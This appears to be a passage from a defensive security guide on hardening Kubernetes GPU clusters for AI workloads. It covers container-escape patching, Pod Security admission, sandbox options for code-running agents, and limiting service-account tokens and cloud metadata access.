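Virtual machines can also fail to isolate workloads. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reported a kernel flaw that let a virtual machine read the host's memory in live sandboxes at Vercel, a cloud company. Researchers ran code on the host only in the laboratory.

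In December 2026, the South Korean provider NHN Cloud said attackers had used flaws in NVIDIA's GPU drivers to breach containers and a hypervisor, the software that separates virtual machines. NHN Cloud had not named the flaws, according to ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026), so it is unclear whether an up-to-date driver would have stopped the attack. The attack is still a good reason to patch the driver as well as the toolkit.

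### Taking an inventory

Kubernetes shows each node's kernel and containerd versions, but normally not its runc or NVIDIA toolkit versions. To find those, an engineer has to query the nodes or use an inventory tool. As of December 2026, the minimum versions below include fixes for the flaws in this section.

| Component | Minimum version | When an update takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| runc | 1.3.6 or 1.4.3 | For each container started afterwards |
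| containerd | 2.1.9, 2.2.5 or 2.3.2 | After containerd restarts |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit | 1.19.1 | For each container started afterwards |
| NVIDIA driver | The latest security release for its branch | After the driver reloads, which means stopping GPU work |
| Linux kernel | The distribution's latest security update | After a reboot, or at once with a live patch that covers the flaw |

For clusters that use the GPU Operator, version 26.7.0 installs toolkit 1.20.0 by default, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for the operator.

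Linux distributions often add a fix to an older version without adopting the new version number, so a package that looks too old may be safe. Operators can check the distribution's advisory. The fixes can also take a while to arrive. Ubuntu released its containerd fixes a week after the June 2026 announcement, according to *USN-8472-1* (2026). Amazon Linux took 19 days to ship the toolkit fix of July 2026, according to *CVE-2026-24260* (2026).

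The inventory should also include the toolkit's settings. The setting that restores the old library mounts should be off everywhere. If someone disabled the enable-cuda-compat hook as a stopgap, recording that will save time when a container later fails to find the CUDA version it needs.

### Draining GPU nodes in order

Draining a node means moving its pods elsewhere so that engineers can work on it. For a large model this takes time, and there may be no free GPU for it. A workable order is:

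1. Update one node that carries little traffic, then start a test pod on it that uses the GPU.
2. Continue with nodes that run public or untrusted images, nodes that several customers or teams share, and machines that build images. Do the rest after that.
3. Before draining each node, start another copy of its model server on an updated node. Wait until the weights have loaded and the server answers a test prompt.
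4. Drain the old node, update it and reboot it. Read the versions from the running system, run the GPU test again and let pods return.

The test node matters because security fixes for runtimes sometimes break things. Ubuntu's first update for the November 2025 runc flaws caused a regression, which *USN-7851-2* (2025) corrected. Red Hat found that on some OpenShift clusters, where the crun runtime can replace runc, GPU pods could not start and the GPU Operator's validator pod could fail with an error mentioning NVIDIA's hook. The validator pod is worth checking after every update.

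A Kubernetes PodDisruptionBudget limits how many copies of a service planned maintenance can remove at once, so it can keep a drain from taking the model offline. If there is only one copy and the budget requires one, the drain will wait.

Suppose 12 nodes each serve one copy of a model and a thirteenth is free. If loading the model takes 25 minutes and updating a node takes 15, each node needs 40 minutes, and updating all 12 one at a time takes about eight hours. A second free node would cut this to about four hours. Renting an extra GPU node for a day may be worth the money if the alternative is leaving the cluster vulnerable for another week.

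On a managed service, replacing nodes with new ones built from an updated machine image is often simpler than patching them. A node that may already be compromised should be replaced anyway, because patching does not remove an intruder.

### When a node cannot be drained yet

Engineers can often patch the runtime without stopping the model. runc and the toolkit's hooks start anew for each container, so replacing them does not affect running containers. Ashur and Hassan describe the NVIDIAScape fix as a drop-in upgrade that needs no new driver or kernel. containerd normally leaves its containers running while it restarts. Still, engineers should test the restart on another node first, in case running pods lose access to the GPU.

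If even that has to wait, engineers can cordon the node, which stops the scheduler from placing new pods on it. The runc and toolkit flaws need a malicious container to start, so a cordoned node that keeps running one trusted model server is at fairly low risk from them. A cordoned node still receives the pods that Kubernetes runs on every node, and someone who can create pods can bypass the scheduler by assigning one to the node directly. An admission policy can block such direct assignments.

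None of this helps against a kernel flaw that an attacker can use from inside the running model server. Some distributions offer live patches, which change the kernel without a reboot, but these don't cover every flaw. If there is no live patch for the flaw, the node needs a reboot soon.

A model that can't stay available while one node is offline for 40 minutes would also go down if that node's hardware failed. Running a second copy on another node would solve both problems.

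### Signs of an escape

| Signal | When it appears | Common harmless causes |
|---|---|---|
| runc refuses to start a container and logs a possible attack | When an attempt fails | Heavy file activity on a busy node |
| A runtime helper, such as an NVIDIA hook, loads a library from the container's files | As the escape happens | Few, if any |
| A container gains access to the node's file system or the runtime's control socket | Partway through some escapes | Monitoring and storage tools that mount these on purpose |
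| A process outside any container descends from a container or a hook | After the escape | The runtime's own short-lived helpers |
| An unexpected process writes to the node's system files or kernel settings | Usually after the escape | Updates and node configuration tools |
| The kernel loads a new module | After the escape | Driver installation and updates |

Of these, only the refusal to start gives a warning while the node is still safe. It can be a false alarm. Sarai reports that an early version of the November 2025 patches produced the error on busy systems, at a rate of perhaps 3% in the worst case. The public releases correct this, so the error should now be rare enough to investigate each time it appears.

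Ashur and Hassan say Upwind's sensor raises an alert when a library is injected into NVIDIA's hook program, before the attacker has full control. But in NVIDIAScape, the attacker's code runs as root as soon as the hook loads it. An alert is unlikely to reach anyone in time, so only a rule that blocks the load would stop the escape. This load is a good candidate for blocking because there is no good reason for the hook to load code from an image.

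CVE-2024-0132 left more opportunity for detection. The attacker first gained read access to the node's files and then had to use the runtime's socket to gain full control, which a sensor could catch. Trend Micro recommends watching for containers with unauthorized access to the host's file system, and for unusual growth in the node's mount table, which can indicate a related denial-of-service attack.

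Starting a container through that socket bypasses the API server, so the audit log will not show it. Comparing the containers running on each node with the pods the API server has assigned to that node can reveal the extra container.

Rules based on a process's ancestry can also miss the runc attacks that change a kernel setting to make the kernel start the attacker's program. That program runs with full privileges on the node, but no container appears among its ancestors. A rule that reports changes to the kernel's crash-handling settings would detect these attacks, and few programs have a reason to change those settings after a node has started.

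A new kernel module is a strong sign of compromise on an ordinary node, but a less reliable one on a GPU node, where legitimate software also loads modules. The GPU Operator's own pods run privileged, restart containerd, and load and unload modules, according to NVIDIA's *Security Considerations*. These restarts and module changes should coincide with a planned driver change or a reboot. A module that loads at another time, or that doesn't belong to the driver, probably means an attacker already has root.

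## Restricting what a pod may request and choosing a stronger boundary

A fully patched node offers little protection if a pod has permission to use the node directly. A pod's specification can request access to parts of the node, and Kubernetes grants it unless an admission policy (a check that accepts or rejects an object before the API server stores it) rejects the pod. An intruder in a pod with this access can reach the node without exploiting a software flaw. So can someone who steals a credential that allows creating pods, because they can create a pod that requests this access.

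### Settings that open the node

| Setting | What it gives the pod | Why an AI workload might ask for it |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged mode | All capabilities and the node's devices, without the usual filters; in practice, control of the node | Installing GPU drivers |
| Host path volume | A file or directory on the node, which can be its whole disk | Keeping a copy of the weights on a fast local disk |
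| Runtime socket, mounted as a host path | The ability to have the runtime start any container, including a privileged one | Building images; some monitoring tools |
| Host process namespace | A view of every process on the node and, with enough privilege, their memory and environment variables | Runtime sensors; debugging |
| Host network | The node's own addresses and the services that listen only for local connections; network policies often stop applying | Fast links between GPU nodes |
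| Host IPC namespace | Memory that processes on the node share with each other | Inference across several GPUs |

Making a host mount read-only gives limited protection. A container can still use the runtime's socket through the mount, as with CVE-2024-0132, and a read-only mount of the node's disk can also expose the kubelet's credentials and other pods' tokens.

A model server can usually do without all six. Kubernetes can offer a local disk as a persistent volume, which the pod claims without naming a path on the node. An in-memory volume can provide the shared memory that multi-GPU inference needs. Fast networking between nodes is harder to provide without them, though some network plugins can give a pod its own high-speed interface.

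### The three levels

Kubernetes' *Pod Security Standards* sorts pod settings into three levels:

- Privileged has no restrictions.
- Baseline forbids every setting in the table above. It also stops a pod from adding powerful capabilities, turning off the seccomp filter or removing the covers from sensitive files in /proc. A container may still run as root, and a pod with default settings passes.
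- Restricted includes all of Baseline and requires containers to run as a non-root user, drop all capabilities except one for using low-numbered ports, and choose a seccomp profile explicitly. Processes may not gain privileges after they start, and the pod may use only certain types of volume.

None of these rules covers GPU requests, so a model server can run at the Restricted level and still use a GPU. It may have to mount its weights differently, because Restricted allows persistent volume claims but not NFS volumes defined directly in the pod spec.

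The independent guide *Kubernetes Pod Security Standards* warns that most workloads fail Restricted unless someone has hardened them, and recommends enforcing Baseline first. That order seems right because Baseline blocks the escapes that need no software flaw, while Restricted mostly makes flaws harder to exploit. A team with limited time would gain more from enforcing Baseline in every application namespace than from enforcing Restricted in a few.

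### Report, warn, then enforce

Kubernetes has a built-in controller that applies these levels by namespace. An administrator labels a namespace with the levels to apply, and the controller checks each new pod against them. Kubernetes' *Pod Security Admission* describes three modes for handling a pod that violates a level. Audit adds a note to the audit log, warn shows a message to the person making the request, and enforce rejects the pod. A namespace can use a different level for each mode.

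1. Turn on audit at Baseline in every namespace and collect the violations through at least one deployment and one node replacement. Kubernetes' *Enforcing Pod Security Standards* calls namespaces without any configuration "significant gaps", so the list should include forgotten ones.
2. Turn on warn, so that engineers see the problem when they deploy. Fix the pods or move them to a namespace meant for node agents.
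3. Turn on enforce at Baseline, one namespace at a time. Keep audit and warn on, now at Restricted, to find out what the next step would break.

Enforce mode applies only to pods. Most people create a Deployment, from which Kubernetes creates the pods, so the API server can accept the Deployment and then reject its pods. The engineer's command succeeds, but the model doesn't run. Audit and warn modes also check the Deployment, which is a good reason to leave them on.

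Enforcement also does not stop pods that are already running. A model server that breaks the rules can keep running for months, until someone drains its node and the API server rejects the replacement pod. To avoid discovering this during an urgent patch, an administrator can apply the enforce label as a server-side dry run, which lists the running pods that break the rules.

The rules can change between Kubernetes versions. Kubernetes advises pinning `enforce` to one version and setting `audit` and `warn` to the latest, so that an upgrade reveals new violations without rejecting pods.

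### Node agents that need an exemption

Some pods exist to manage the node. A GPU device plugin reports available GPUs to the kubelet through a socket on the node, so it needs a host path. A storage driver mounts disks for other pods and usually runs privileged. Log collectors read the node's log directory, and runtime sensors need enough privilege to load programs into the kernel.

These agents typically run on every node, so an attacker who tampers with one image could control the whole cluster. The agents' credentials can be just as dangerous. Edera, which sells container isolation, notes in *Your Monitoring Stack Just Became a RCE Vector* that organizations routinely give monitoring tools broad permissions across the cluster.

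Kubernetes has no standard pod security level between Privileged and Baseline because the permissions needed beyond Baseline vary too much by application. A log collector that needs one directory on the node therefore ends up in a namespace where it could request full access to the node.

The controller's own exemptions are even riskier. An administrator can exempt a username, a namespace or a runtime class (which selects how the node runs a pod), and the controller then skips audit and warn as well as enforce. If the administrator instead labels the namespace Privileged for enforce and Baseline for audit, the same agents can run, but each violation still appears in the log.

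A sample configuration in Alauda's *Pod Security Admission* exempts every pod that names the "nvidia" runtime class. Ordinary model servers use that class on many GPU clusters, and anyone who can create a pod can name it, so one line in a pod's description turns off all the checks for that pod. A Kubernetes controller creates pods for other users, so exempting its account also exempts everyone who can create a Deployment.

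Several measures keep exemptions narrow:

- Give each node agent its own namespace, and run no applications there.
- Limit who can create pods in that namespace, run commands in them or change the namespace's labels. Someone who can edit the labels can turn off enforcement.
- Add a custom admission policy that lists what the agent may request, such as one service account, one image digest and one read-only directory. Kubernetes can evaluate such rules itself, without a separate policy server. Signature checks on the image can be part of the same admission step.
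- Separate the parts of a product that need privilege from those that don't. A program that installs GPU drivers needs to control the node, but a dashboard for GPU temperatures does not.

To test the policy, an engineer can add one more host directory to the agent's description and submit it as a dry run. The API server should refuse it.

Some agents may soon need less privilege. Kubernetes normally doesn't let a pod combine the host network with a user namespace. Kubernetes' *KEP-5607* proposes allowing this, and *Kubernetes Security* (Bisi, 2026) lists the feature as beta in December 2026. The change won't help driver installers, because a pod in a user namespace cannot load kernel modules.

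### Comparing stronger boundaries

Even a Restricted pod shares the node's kernel. The options below either reduce what an attacker can do through that kernel or give the pod a separate kernel.

| Boundary | Mechanism | GPU support | Overhead | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User namespaces | Root in the container is an ordinary user on the node | Possible, but needs testing | Probably small | The shared kernel and the GPU driver |
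| gVisor | A program outside the kernel handles most of the container's system calls | Some NVIDIA GPUs and driver versions | Extra work on system calls | gVisor itself, plus the GPU driver if the pod uses a GPU |
| Kata Containers | Each pod runs in a light virtual machine | Yes, but still a preview in some products | Memory for another kernel; slow starts with many GPUs | The hypervisor and the GPU hardware |
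| AWS Nitro Sandboxes | Each pod runs in a virtual machine beside the node | None | Half the compute on some instances | The hypervisor |
| Dedicated nodes | Only pods with the same owner and sensitivity share a machine | Full | Idle capacity | Everything on that node, including the kubelet's credentials |

None of these protects the credentials inside the pod, so a virtual machine alone would not have stopped the 86-second breach. People have also escaped from virtual machines, so the host still needs patches.

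#### User namespaces

User namespaces became stable in Kubernetes 1.36, in April 2026. Setting a pod's `hostUsers` field to false turns them on and gives the pod its own range of user IDs on the node, so an intruder who escapes has few rights over the node or other pods' files. According to Kubernetes' *User Namespaces*, attackers could not exploit several vulnerabilities rated High or Critical when the feature was on. User namespaces help less against flaws in the kernel itself, which the pod still shares with the node.

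Large volumes used to slow pod startup because the kubelet had to change the owner of every file first. The kernel now translates the IDs when it mounts the volume, which the release announcement describes as instant (Kubernetes, 2026), so hundreds of gigabytes of weights should not delay the start.

To run pods in user namespaces, a node needs containerd 2.0 and runc 1.2, or their equivalents, and in practice Linux 6.3 or later. These pods cannot mount NFS volumes, which rules out user namespaces for clusters that share model weights over NFS. GPU teams should test with a real computation, since CUDA can fail to start in a user namespace even when the GPU's device files are visible.

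A related feature runs the kubelet itself without root. It reached beta in version 1.37, but some network plugin installers still need real root (Kubernetes, 2026). GPU driver installers do too, so CPU nodes are the more obvious place to try the feature.

#### gVisor

gVisor is Google's open-source sandbox. It answers most system calls itself and makes a much smaller set of calls to the node's kernel. GPUs fit this design badly. In KubeFM's *GPU Containers as a Service* (2026), the engineer Landon Clipp explains that NVIDIA keeps changing the interface to its driver, so Google has to update gVisor for every driver release and supports only a handful of GPUs. A team that uses gVisor with GPUs may have to delay a driver's security update until gVisor supports it.

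gVisor suits CPU work better. Kim and Moritz (2026), in *gVisor sandboxes for Ray clusters on GKE*, report starting 100,000 sandboxes in 17.3 seconds across thousands of nodes. That is fast enough for almost any fleet of agents, but it says nothing about how much gVisor slows a program once it is running. Programs that constantly open files or connections should expect the largest cost.

#### Kata Containers

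Kata Containers gives each pod its own kernel inside a virtual machine. If the pod needs a GPU, the node hands the device to the virtual machine, where the driver then runs. An attacker who exploited a driver flaw would therefore compromise the pod's kernel first, not the node's.

Clipp built a GPU service for several customers this way and found that most NVIDIA tools for Kubernetes assume the driver is on the node. Virtual machines with eight GPUs at first took more than 30 minutes to boot, but newer kernels and other changes cut that to minutes. In the earlier example of updating 12 GPU nodes one at a time, an extra 30 minutes per node would have increased the total time from eight hours to 14.

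Support for virtual-machine isolation varies by platform and GPU. Red Hat's *Chapter 1. Discover* lists the OpenShift version as generally available without GPUs. With NVIDIA's H100, it is a technology preview on physical servers and a developer preview on Azure, with no support listed on AWS or Google Cloud. The Stack reports that Microsoft uses Kata for pod sandboxing in Azure's Kubernetes service and that Kata has required physical servers on Amazon EKS.

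#### AWS Nitro Sandboxes

AWS launched Nitro Sandboxes on November 9, 2026 (Cross, 2026, *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Give AI Agents Hardware Isolation*). A pod on EKS opts in by naming a runtime class. Its virtual machine runs beside the node's rather than inside it, so Amazon's Nitro hypervisor separates the two directly (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes*). A second, confidential mode also protects the pod from the node's administrators and can withhold secrets until the sandbox proves what code it is running.

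InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) reports that the sandboxes have no GPU passthrough, are limited to five per virtual CPU, and get half the compute on instances whose cores run two threads each. AWS says performance is near-native and charges nothing extra for the feature, but losing half the compute can mean paying for more instances. For example, 200 agents that each use half a virtual CPU on average need 100 virtual CPUs as ordinary containers and about 200 in sandboxes on such an instance. AWS's Arm-based Graviton instances run one thread per core, so they should avoid this penalty.

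#### Dedicated nodes

Reserving nodes for one group of pods is the easiest option for GPUs because it leaves the software unchanged. The nodes need both a taint and an admission policy that controls who may use the matching toleration, because otherwise anyone could add it to a pod spec.

Separate nodes still share an API server and node agents. Andrew Martin told KubeFM that fully separating tenants within one cluster is very difficult, and he favours cloud accounts that a team can tear down and rebuild in full. For customers who might attack one another, a separate cluster in a separate account is safer than a separate node.

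### Choosing a boundary for four pods

The choice depends mostly on who wrote the code in the pod and who else would suffer if it escaped.

| Pod | Pod Security level | Boundary | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's own model | Restricted | Ordinary container, with a user namespace if the GPU test passes | Nodes reserved for the operator's models |
| A downloaded third-party model | Restricted | A CPU sandbox for inspection and conversion, then an ordinary container | A dedicated GPU node without sensitive pods |
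| A customer's code on a shared GPU | Restricted | A virtual machine with a whole GPU, or a whole node | Never beside another customer in ordinary containers |
| An agent that runs code it wrote | Restricted | gVisor, Kata or a Nitro Sandbox | CPU nodes, with the model elsewhere |

Operators who serve their own model choose the code that runs, so the main worry is a flaw in the serving software. A virtual machine would help, but it adds work and relies on GPU support that some vendors still call a preview. For most teams, patching promptly and running the pod under the Restricted profile are probably a better use of the same effort. Model weights worth many millions of dollars could still justify the virtual machine.

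A downloaded model file may contain code, so the team can first open it in a CPU sandbox with no credentials or outside network access and convert it to a format that holds only data. If the model needs its own code to run, conversion doesn't solve the problem, and the team should treat that code like a customer's.

Operators should avoid having customers share a GPU at the same time. Time-slicing, in which several containers take turns on one GPU, does not isolate their memory. Some NVIDIA GPUs can divide their memory and processing units in hardware, which isolates containers much better, but containers on the same node still share a kernel and driver. Giving each customer a whole GPU in their own virtual machine avoids this. If fast links join several GPUs, the operator must also divide those links between customers and should reset each GPU before giving it to the next customer.

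The code an agent writes rarely needs the GPU that runs its model, which makes the agent easier to isolate. It can call the model over the network. E2B's *Account, billing & limits* describes a commercial service built this way, with CPU-only sandboxes that call a model provider. Red Hat (2026) supports Kata in its version of Agent Sandbox, and Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* offers both gVisor and small virtual machines. InfoQ (2026) reports that AWS and Azure use virtual machines, Google uses gVisor and Cloudflare uses containers. Either gVisor or a virtual machine is a large improvement on an ordinary container, so a team can reasonably use whichever its cloud already supports. The sandbox still needs a short list of permitted network destinations.

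### Signs that a pod has too much access

| Signal | Where to look | Common harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Someone creates a pod with host access | Audit log, at the Request level | An upgrade of a node agent |
| The API server rejects a pod | Audit log, response 403 | An engineer using an old configuration |
| Someone changes a namespace's Pod Security labels | Audit log | A planned policy change |
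| The number of exempt requests rises | The metric `pod_security_exemptions_total` | New nodes starting their agents |
| A pod lacks its required runtime class | A regular search of running pods | A pod older than the policy |

Host access outside the agents' namespaces should trigger an immediate alert. The rule should also cover debug containers, which an engineer can add to a running pod and which the audit log records under a separate subresource. A single rejected pod is usually a mistake, but if the same identity is used to try several forms of host access in a row, someone is probably looking for a gap. When a rejected request comes from a Deployment, it appears under a Kubernetes controller's name, so the investigator has to look up who created or changed the Deployment.

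A missing runtime class is easy to overlook because Kubernetes starts the pod as an ordinary container and the agent works as usual without its sandbox. An admission policy should reject such pods in the agents' namespace. Bisi notes that policies that automatically fill in the field became stable in version 1.36, but the check is still worth having in case someone removes the automatic rule. Kubernetes has no standard definition of a sandboxed pod, so the check has to list the accepted classes by name. To confirm that the sandbox is real, an engineer can compare the kernel version inside a test pod with the node's. If they match, the pod may be sharing the node's kernel.

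Admission policies cannot stop a container that someone starts from the node itself, through the runtime's socket or a file that the kubelet reads.

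## Limiting and watching service-account tokens

A pod that passes every Restricted check still gets a service-account token by default. Pod Security levels limit what a pod can do to its node, but they don't affect what its service account can do through the API server. An intruder who can read the pod's token file can copy the token and use it from any machine that can reach the API server.

### What a token contains

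A service-account token is a JSON Web Token, a piece of text that the cluster signs but does not encrypt. Anyone with a copy can read it and use it, but nobody can alter it without breaking the signature. A model server's token might contain these fields:

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The cluster's own web address | Identifies the cluster that signed the token |
| Subject | Service account "model-server" in the namespace "inference" | The identity to which RBAC rules apply |
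| Audience | The API server | The service that should accept the token |
| Expiry | A date and time | The moment after which the token is useless |
| Bound pod | "model-server-7", with a unique ID | Ties the token to one pod |
| Token ID | A random identifier | Lets an investigator follow one token through the audit log |

The API server checks a token's signature, expiry and audience, then confirms that the pod and service account still exist. Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts* explains that deleting the pod invalidates its tokens no later than a minute after the time allowed for shutdown ends. The token also contains the name of the pod's node, but the API server does not verify that name. It also does not check that a request comes from the pod, so a stolen token works from elsewhere.

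Services outside the cluster can check a token's signature with the cluster's public keys. A service that does only this will accept the token until it expires, even if the pod no longer exists.

Someone who steals the private signing key can create valid tokens for any account. Since version 1.36, Kubernetes has offered stable support for signing tokens in an external system, such as a hardware security module that never releases the key.

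### How long a mounted token lasts

When someone creates a pod, the API server assigns it the namespace's "default" service account unless the pod's description names another. It also adds a volume for the account's token and mounts it in every container. The kubelet then gets a new token through the TokenRequest API and writes it to that volume.

Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods* confirms that the kubelet requests a new token once the old one has passed 80% of its lifetime or is more than 24 hours old. The program in the container has to reread the token file, and every five minutes is usually enough.

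Kubernetes gives the default token lifetime as one hour, but a stolen token can work for much longer. Some old programs read the token file only once, so the API server extends the tokens it mounts by default to as much as a year, according to its reference page. A sample token in the Kubernetes documentation expires 365 days after issue. It also contains a warning time, 3,607 seconds after issue, after which the API server considers the token stale but still accepts it. The kubelet replaces the file about every 48 minutes, but the old token keeps working.

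A thief can use one of these mounted tokens for as long as the pod runs, up to a year, unless someone has turned off the extension or set a shorter lifetime. Model servers often run for a long time. Unit 42 recommends these tokens because a thief gets only brief access, but that requires one of those two changes.

| Kind of token | Lifetime | Does deleting the pod end it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mounted by default | Up to a year | Yes |
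| Mounted from a volume that the team defines | Whatever the team sets, such as an hour | Yes |
| Requested by hand through TokenRequest | Whatever the caller asks for, up to the cluster's maximum | Only if the caller tied it to the pod |
| Old kind, stored in a Secret | No expiry | No |

A Secret is the Kubernetes object for storing passwords and keys. Before version 1.22, Kubernetes automatically mounted non-expiring service-account tokens stored in Secrets into pods, and administrators can still create such tokens. They are the most dangerous tokens to have stolen, because a copy taken years ago may still work.

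### What RBAC allows the holder to do

A token gives its holder the permissions of its service account. In RBAC, a role lists permitted actions on types of object, and a binding gives that role to an identity, either in one namespace or across the cluster. RBAC has no rules that deny access, so an account's permissions are the sum of all its bindings. Every service account also belongs to the group `system:serviceaccounts`, so a role given to that group applies to every pod with a token.

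Suppose a model server needs to read one settings object when it starts. Either of these roles would let it work:

| | Narrow role | Over-broad role |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | The namespace "inference" | The whole cluster |
| Permitted actions | Read one named settings object | Read all settings and Secrets, and create pods |
| What a thief can do | Read the same settings | Read every password stored in the cluster, and run pods under any service account |

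Anyone who can create a pod in a namespace can assign it any service account there and read that account's token from inside the pod. So a harmless-looking account that can create pods effectively has the permissions of the most powerful account in the namespace. The right to create a Deployment has the same effect.

Limiting a role to one namespace works only if Kubernetes enforces the boundary correctly. Last Week in Kubernetes Development's *Week Ending September 27, 2026* (2026) reported CVE-2026-2270, a flaw in the controller for StatefulSets, which are groups of pods with stable names. Someone who could write StatefulSets and their revision records in one namespace could make the controller create a pod in another. Versions 1.34.12, 1.35.9, 1.36.5 and 1.37.1 fix the flaw.

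### A theft at a cryptocurrency exchange

Unit 42 describes a break-in from mid-2025 in which one account's permissions determined how far the attackers got. It links the attack to Slow Pisces, a North Korean state-sponsored group also known as Lazarus.

1. The attackers used a targeted phishing message to take over a developer's workstation.
2. The developer had an active, privileged cloud session. The attackers used it to start a malicious pod in the production cluster.
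3. The pod exposed its mounted token, which belonged to a management account used by deployment automation. That account had broad RBAC permissions.
4. With the token, the attackers listed Secrets, interacted with pods in several namespaces and placed a backdoor in a production pod.
5. They moved on to the exchange's cloud systems, collected more credentials and reached its financial infrastructure. They stole millions in cryptocurrency.

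Short-lived tokens would probably have helped little here, because the attackers controlled a running pod and the kubelet automatically renews a running pod's token. Turning off token mounting on the exchange's existing pods would not have helped either. A narrower role for the automation account would have limited steps 4 and 5. An admission policy that allowed only known images to use that account might have stopped step 2.

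Deployment tools need broad permissions more often than model servers do, so they are a good place to start a review. Some can use a different service account for each namespace, so that one stolen token doesn't give access to every namespace.

### Five changes and what they can break

#### Turn off mounting

The API server's audit log records which service accounts send it requests. If an account has sent none during a deployment, a node replacement and a failover, its pods probably don't need a token. Setting `automountServiceAccountToken` to false on the account or in the pod spec stops Kubernetes from mounting one automatically. The pod's setting takes precedence, so anyone who writes a pod spec can turn mounting back on unless an admission policy forbids it.

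Turning off the default token mount breaks programs that use the API server to find other pods, choose a leader or read settings. These may include servers that spread one model over several nodes. Often only a helper container needs the token. In that case, the team can still turn off the default mount, then define a token volume and mount it only in the helper.

A running pod keeps its token until someone replaces the pod. For a large model, that means loading the weights again, so the change can wait for the next planned deployment. An engineer should then check that the new pod has no token file.

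#### Give each model service its own account

Pods that share a service account share its permissions, so an intruder in any of them can use permissions that only one service needs. If each service has its own account, the audit log also shows which service a stolen token came from.

A pod under a new service account may be unable to fetch its image, because Kubernetes copies the credentials for private image registries from the service account to the pod. Cloud permissions tied to the old account's name also stop working. Kubernetes doesn't allow changing the service account of an existing pod, so switching accounts requires a replacement pod.

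The "default" account should then have no permissions at all, because every pod whose author forgets to name an account will use it.

#### Cut the role

The team can use the audit log to see what the account does and start the new role from those actions. If the new role breaks something, it is usually a rare operation, such as a failover or an upgrade, that did not happen while the team was watching. The team can then search the log for the account's requests that were refused with response code 403, identify the missing permission and restore only that one.

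An administrator can check the result by querying the API server for the account's permissions. The list should be short for a model server, and any right to create pods, read Secrets in bulk, request tokens or change roles needs an explanation.

#### Set the audience and the lifetime

Kubernetes doesn't let a team change the audience or lifetime of the default token, so a team that wants other values has to define its own token volume. For example, a pod that gets its passwords from a separate vault service can have a token with the audience "vault" and a lifetime of one hour. The API server rejects that token, so a thief could not use it against the cluster. A pod that needs both the vault and the API server should have a separate token for each.

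Programs that read the token file only at startup will fail when the first token expires. Alibaba Cloud's *[Product Change] Resolve ServiceAccount token expiration issues in Kubernetes 1.22+* warns that the official Go client library does not reload tokens in versions before 11.0.0 or 0.15.0, depending on the numbering scheme.

An API server administrator can also turn off the one-year extension for the whole cluster with the `service-account-extend-token-expiration` flag. Trend Micro lists this among the basic checks from the Center for Internet Security, which publishes configuration benchmarks. Lowering the cluster's maximum token lifetime is not a substitute, because the maximum does not apply to the extension.

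The metric `serviceaccount_stale_tokens_total` counts uses of tokens past their warning time, so operators can check in advance whether anything would break. Customers of a managed service usually can't change the flag, but they can still define token volumes.

#### Remove old permanent tokens

Kubernetes automatically cleans up some old service-account tokens. If Kubernetes generated the token, no pod mounts it and nobody has used it for a year, the cluster marks it invalid, then deletes it after another year without use. It doesn't clean up permanent tokens that an administrator created by hand, or any token still in use, including one that a thief is using.

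A search for Secrets of the type `kubernetes.io/service-account-token` finds both kinds, and a label shows when each was last used. Deleting the Secret invalidates the token. Anything that breaks as a result is likely to be outside the cluster, such as a build server or a years-old dashboard. If no pods use the same account, the team can remove its role bindings for a few days before deleting the Secret, which is easy to reverse if something stops working.

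Anyone who can create and read Secrets in a namespace can make a non-expiring token for any service account there by creating a Secret of type `kubernetes.io/service-account-token`. An admission policy that rejects Secrets of this type prevents that.

### Permission to request other accounts' tokens

An intruder can get around all of this if the account they hold is allowed to call TokenRequest for other accounts. They can then request a more powerful account's token directly from the API server, without having to find a pod that runs under that account.

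Elastic's *Kubernetes Service Account Token Created via TokenRequest API* points out that requesting a token this way leaves no trace in the file system, so a runtime sensor that watches token files will miss it. Only the audit log records the request. If the chosen service account has a cloud identity, the new token can also be used to reach the cloud account.

The caller can also choose the token's lifetime. According to a feature request in Red Hat's tracker, *Allow users to set apiServerArguments --service-account-max-token-expiration*, OpenShift allowed lifetimes of up to 2^32 seconds, or about 136 years. The cluster keeps no list of the tokens it has issued, so an administrator can look for these long-lived tokens only in old audit logs. To prevent such long lifetimes, the administrator can set a maximum on the API server. A caller who asks for more then gets a token with that maximum.

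Few workloads need this permission, though a secrets manager or a deployment tool might. RBAC can limit the permission to named accounts. A role that allows it for every account in the cluster gives close to full administrator access.

### The metadata service

An ordinary pod can often bypass its own service account by requesting the node's cloud credentials from the metadata service, unless someone has blocked access. The node's cloud role needs permissions for everything the node does, such as fetching images and attaching network interfaces, and many teams have added more permissions over time.

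On Amazon EKS, a pod can also use the same credentials to log in to the API server as the node, according to trackr.live. A pod with no token and no RBAC permissions may therefore still get into the cluster under the node's identity.

AWS lets an administrator require the newer version of its metadata service and set a hop limit of one. The service's reply then can't make the extra network hop from the node to an ordinary pod. Pods on the host network can still reach the service, so the node agents that are exempt from Baseline need a separate review.

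Some of those agents depend on the metadata service. Amazon's block-storage driver can get most node details from the Kubernetes API instead, but trackr.live notes that at least one of the driver's features still needs the metadata service. A team should test the block on a development cluster first. If the block works, a request to the metadata service from an ordinary test pod should time out.

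Kubernetes developers are trying to reduce this dependence. Last Week in Kubernetes Development's *Week Ending October 04, 2026* (2026) describes an experimental change that lets a storage driver's central controller look up details that may require cloud access, so worker nodes no longer need cloud credentials for those lookups. The feature is in alpha, so it isn't ready for production clusters.

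### What a stolen node identity can request

Kubernetes limits what a node's identity may do. According to Kubernetes' *Using Node Authorization*, a kubelet may read the Secrets that pods on its own node use, and since version 1.34 it can read only the pods assigned to that node. Under the design document *KEP-1205*, the kubelet may request service-account tokens only for pods on its node and must tie each token to a pod.

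An admission plugin called NodeRestriction provides part of this protection. It recognises a kubelet by its membership of the `system:nodes` group and by a username that contains the node's name. It does not restrict kubelets that log in any other way, so a cluster with an unusual setup may lack this protection. The usernames in the audit log show whether it does.

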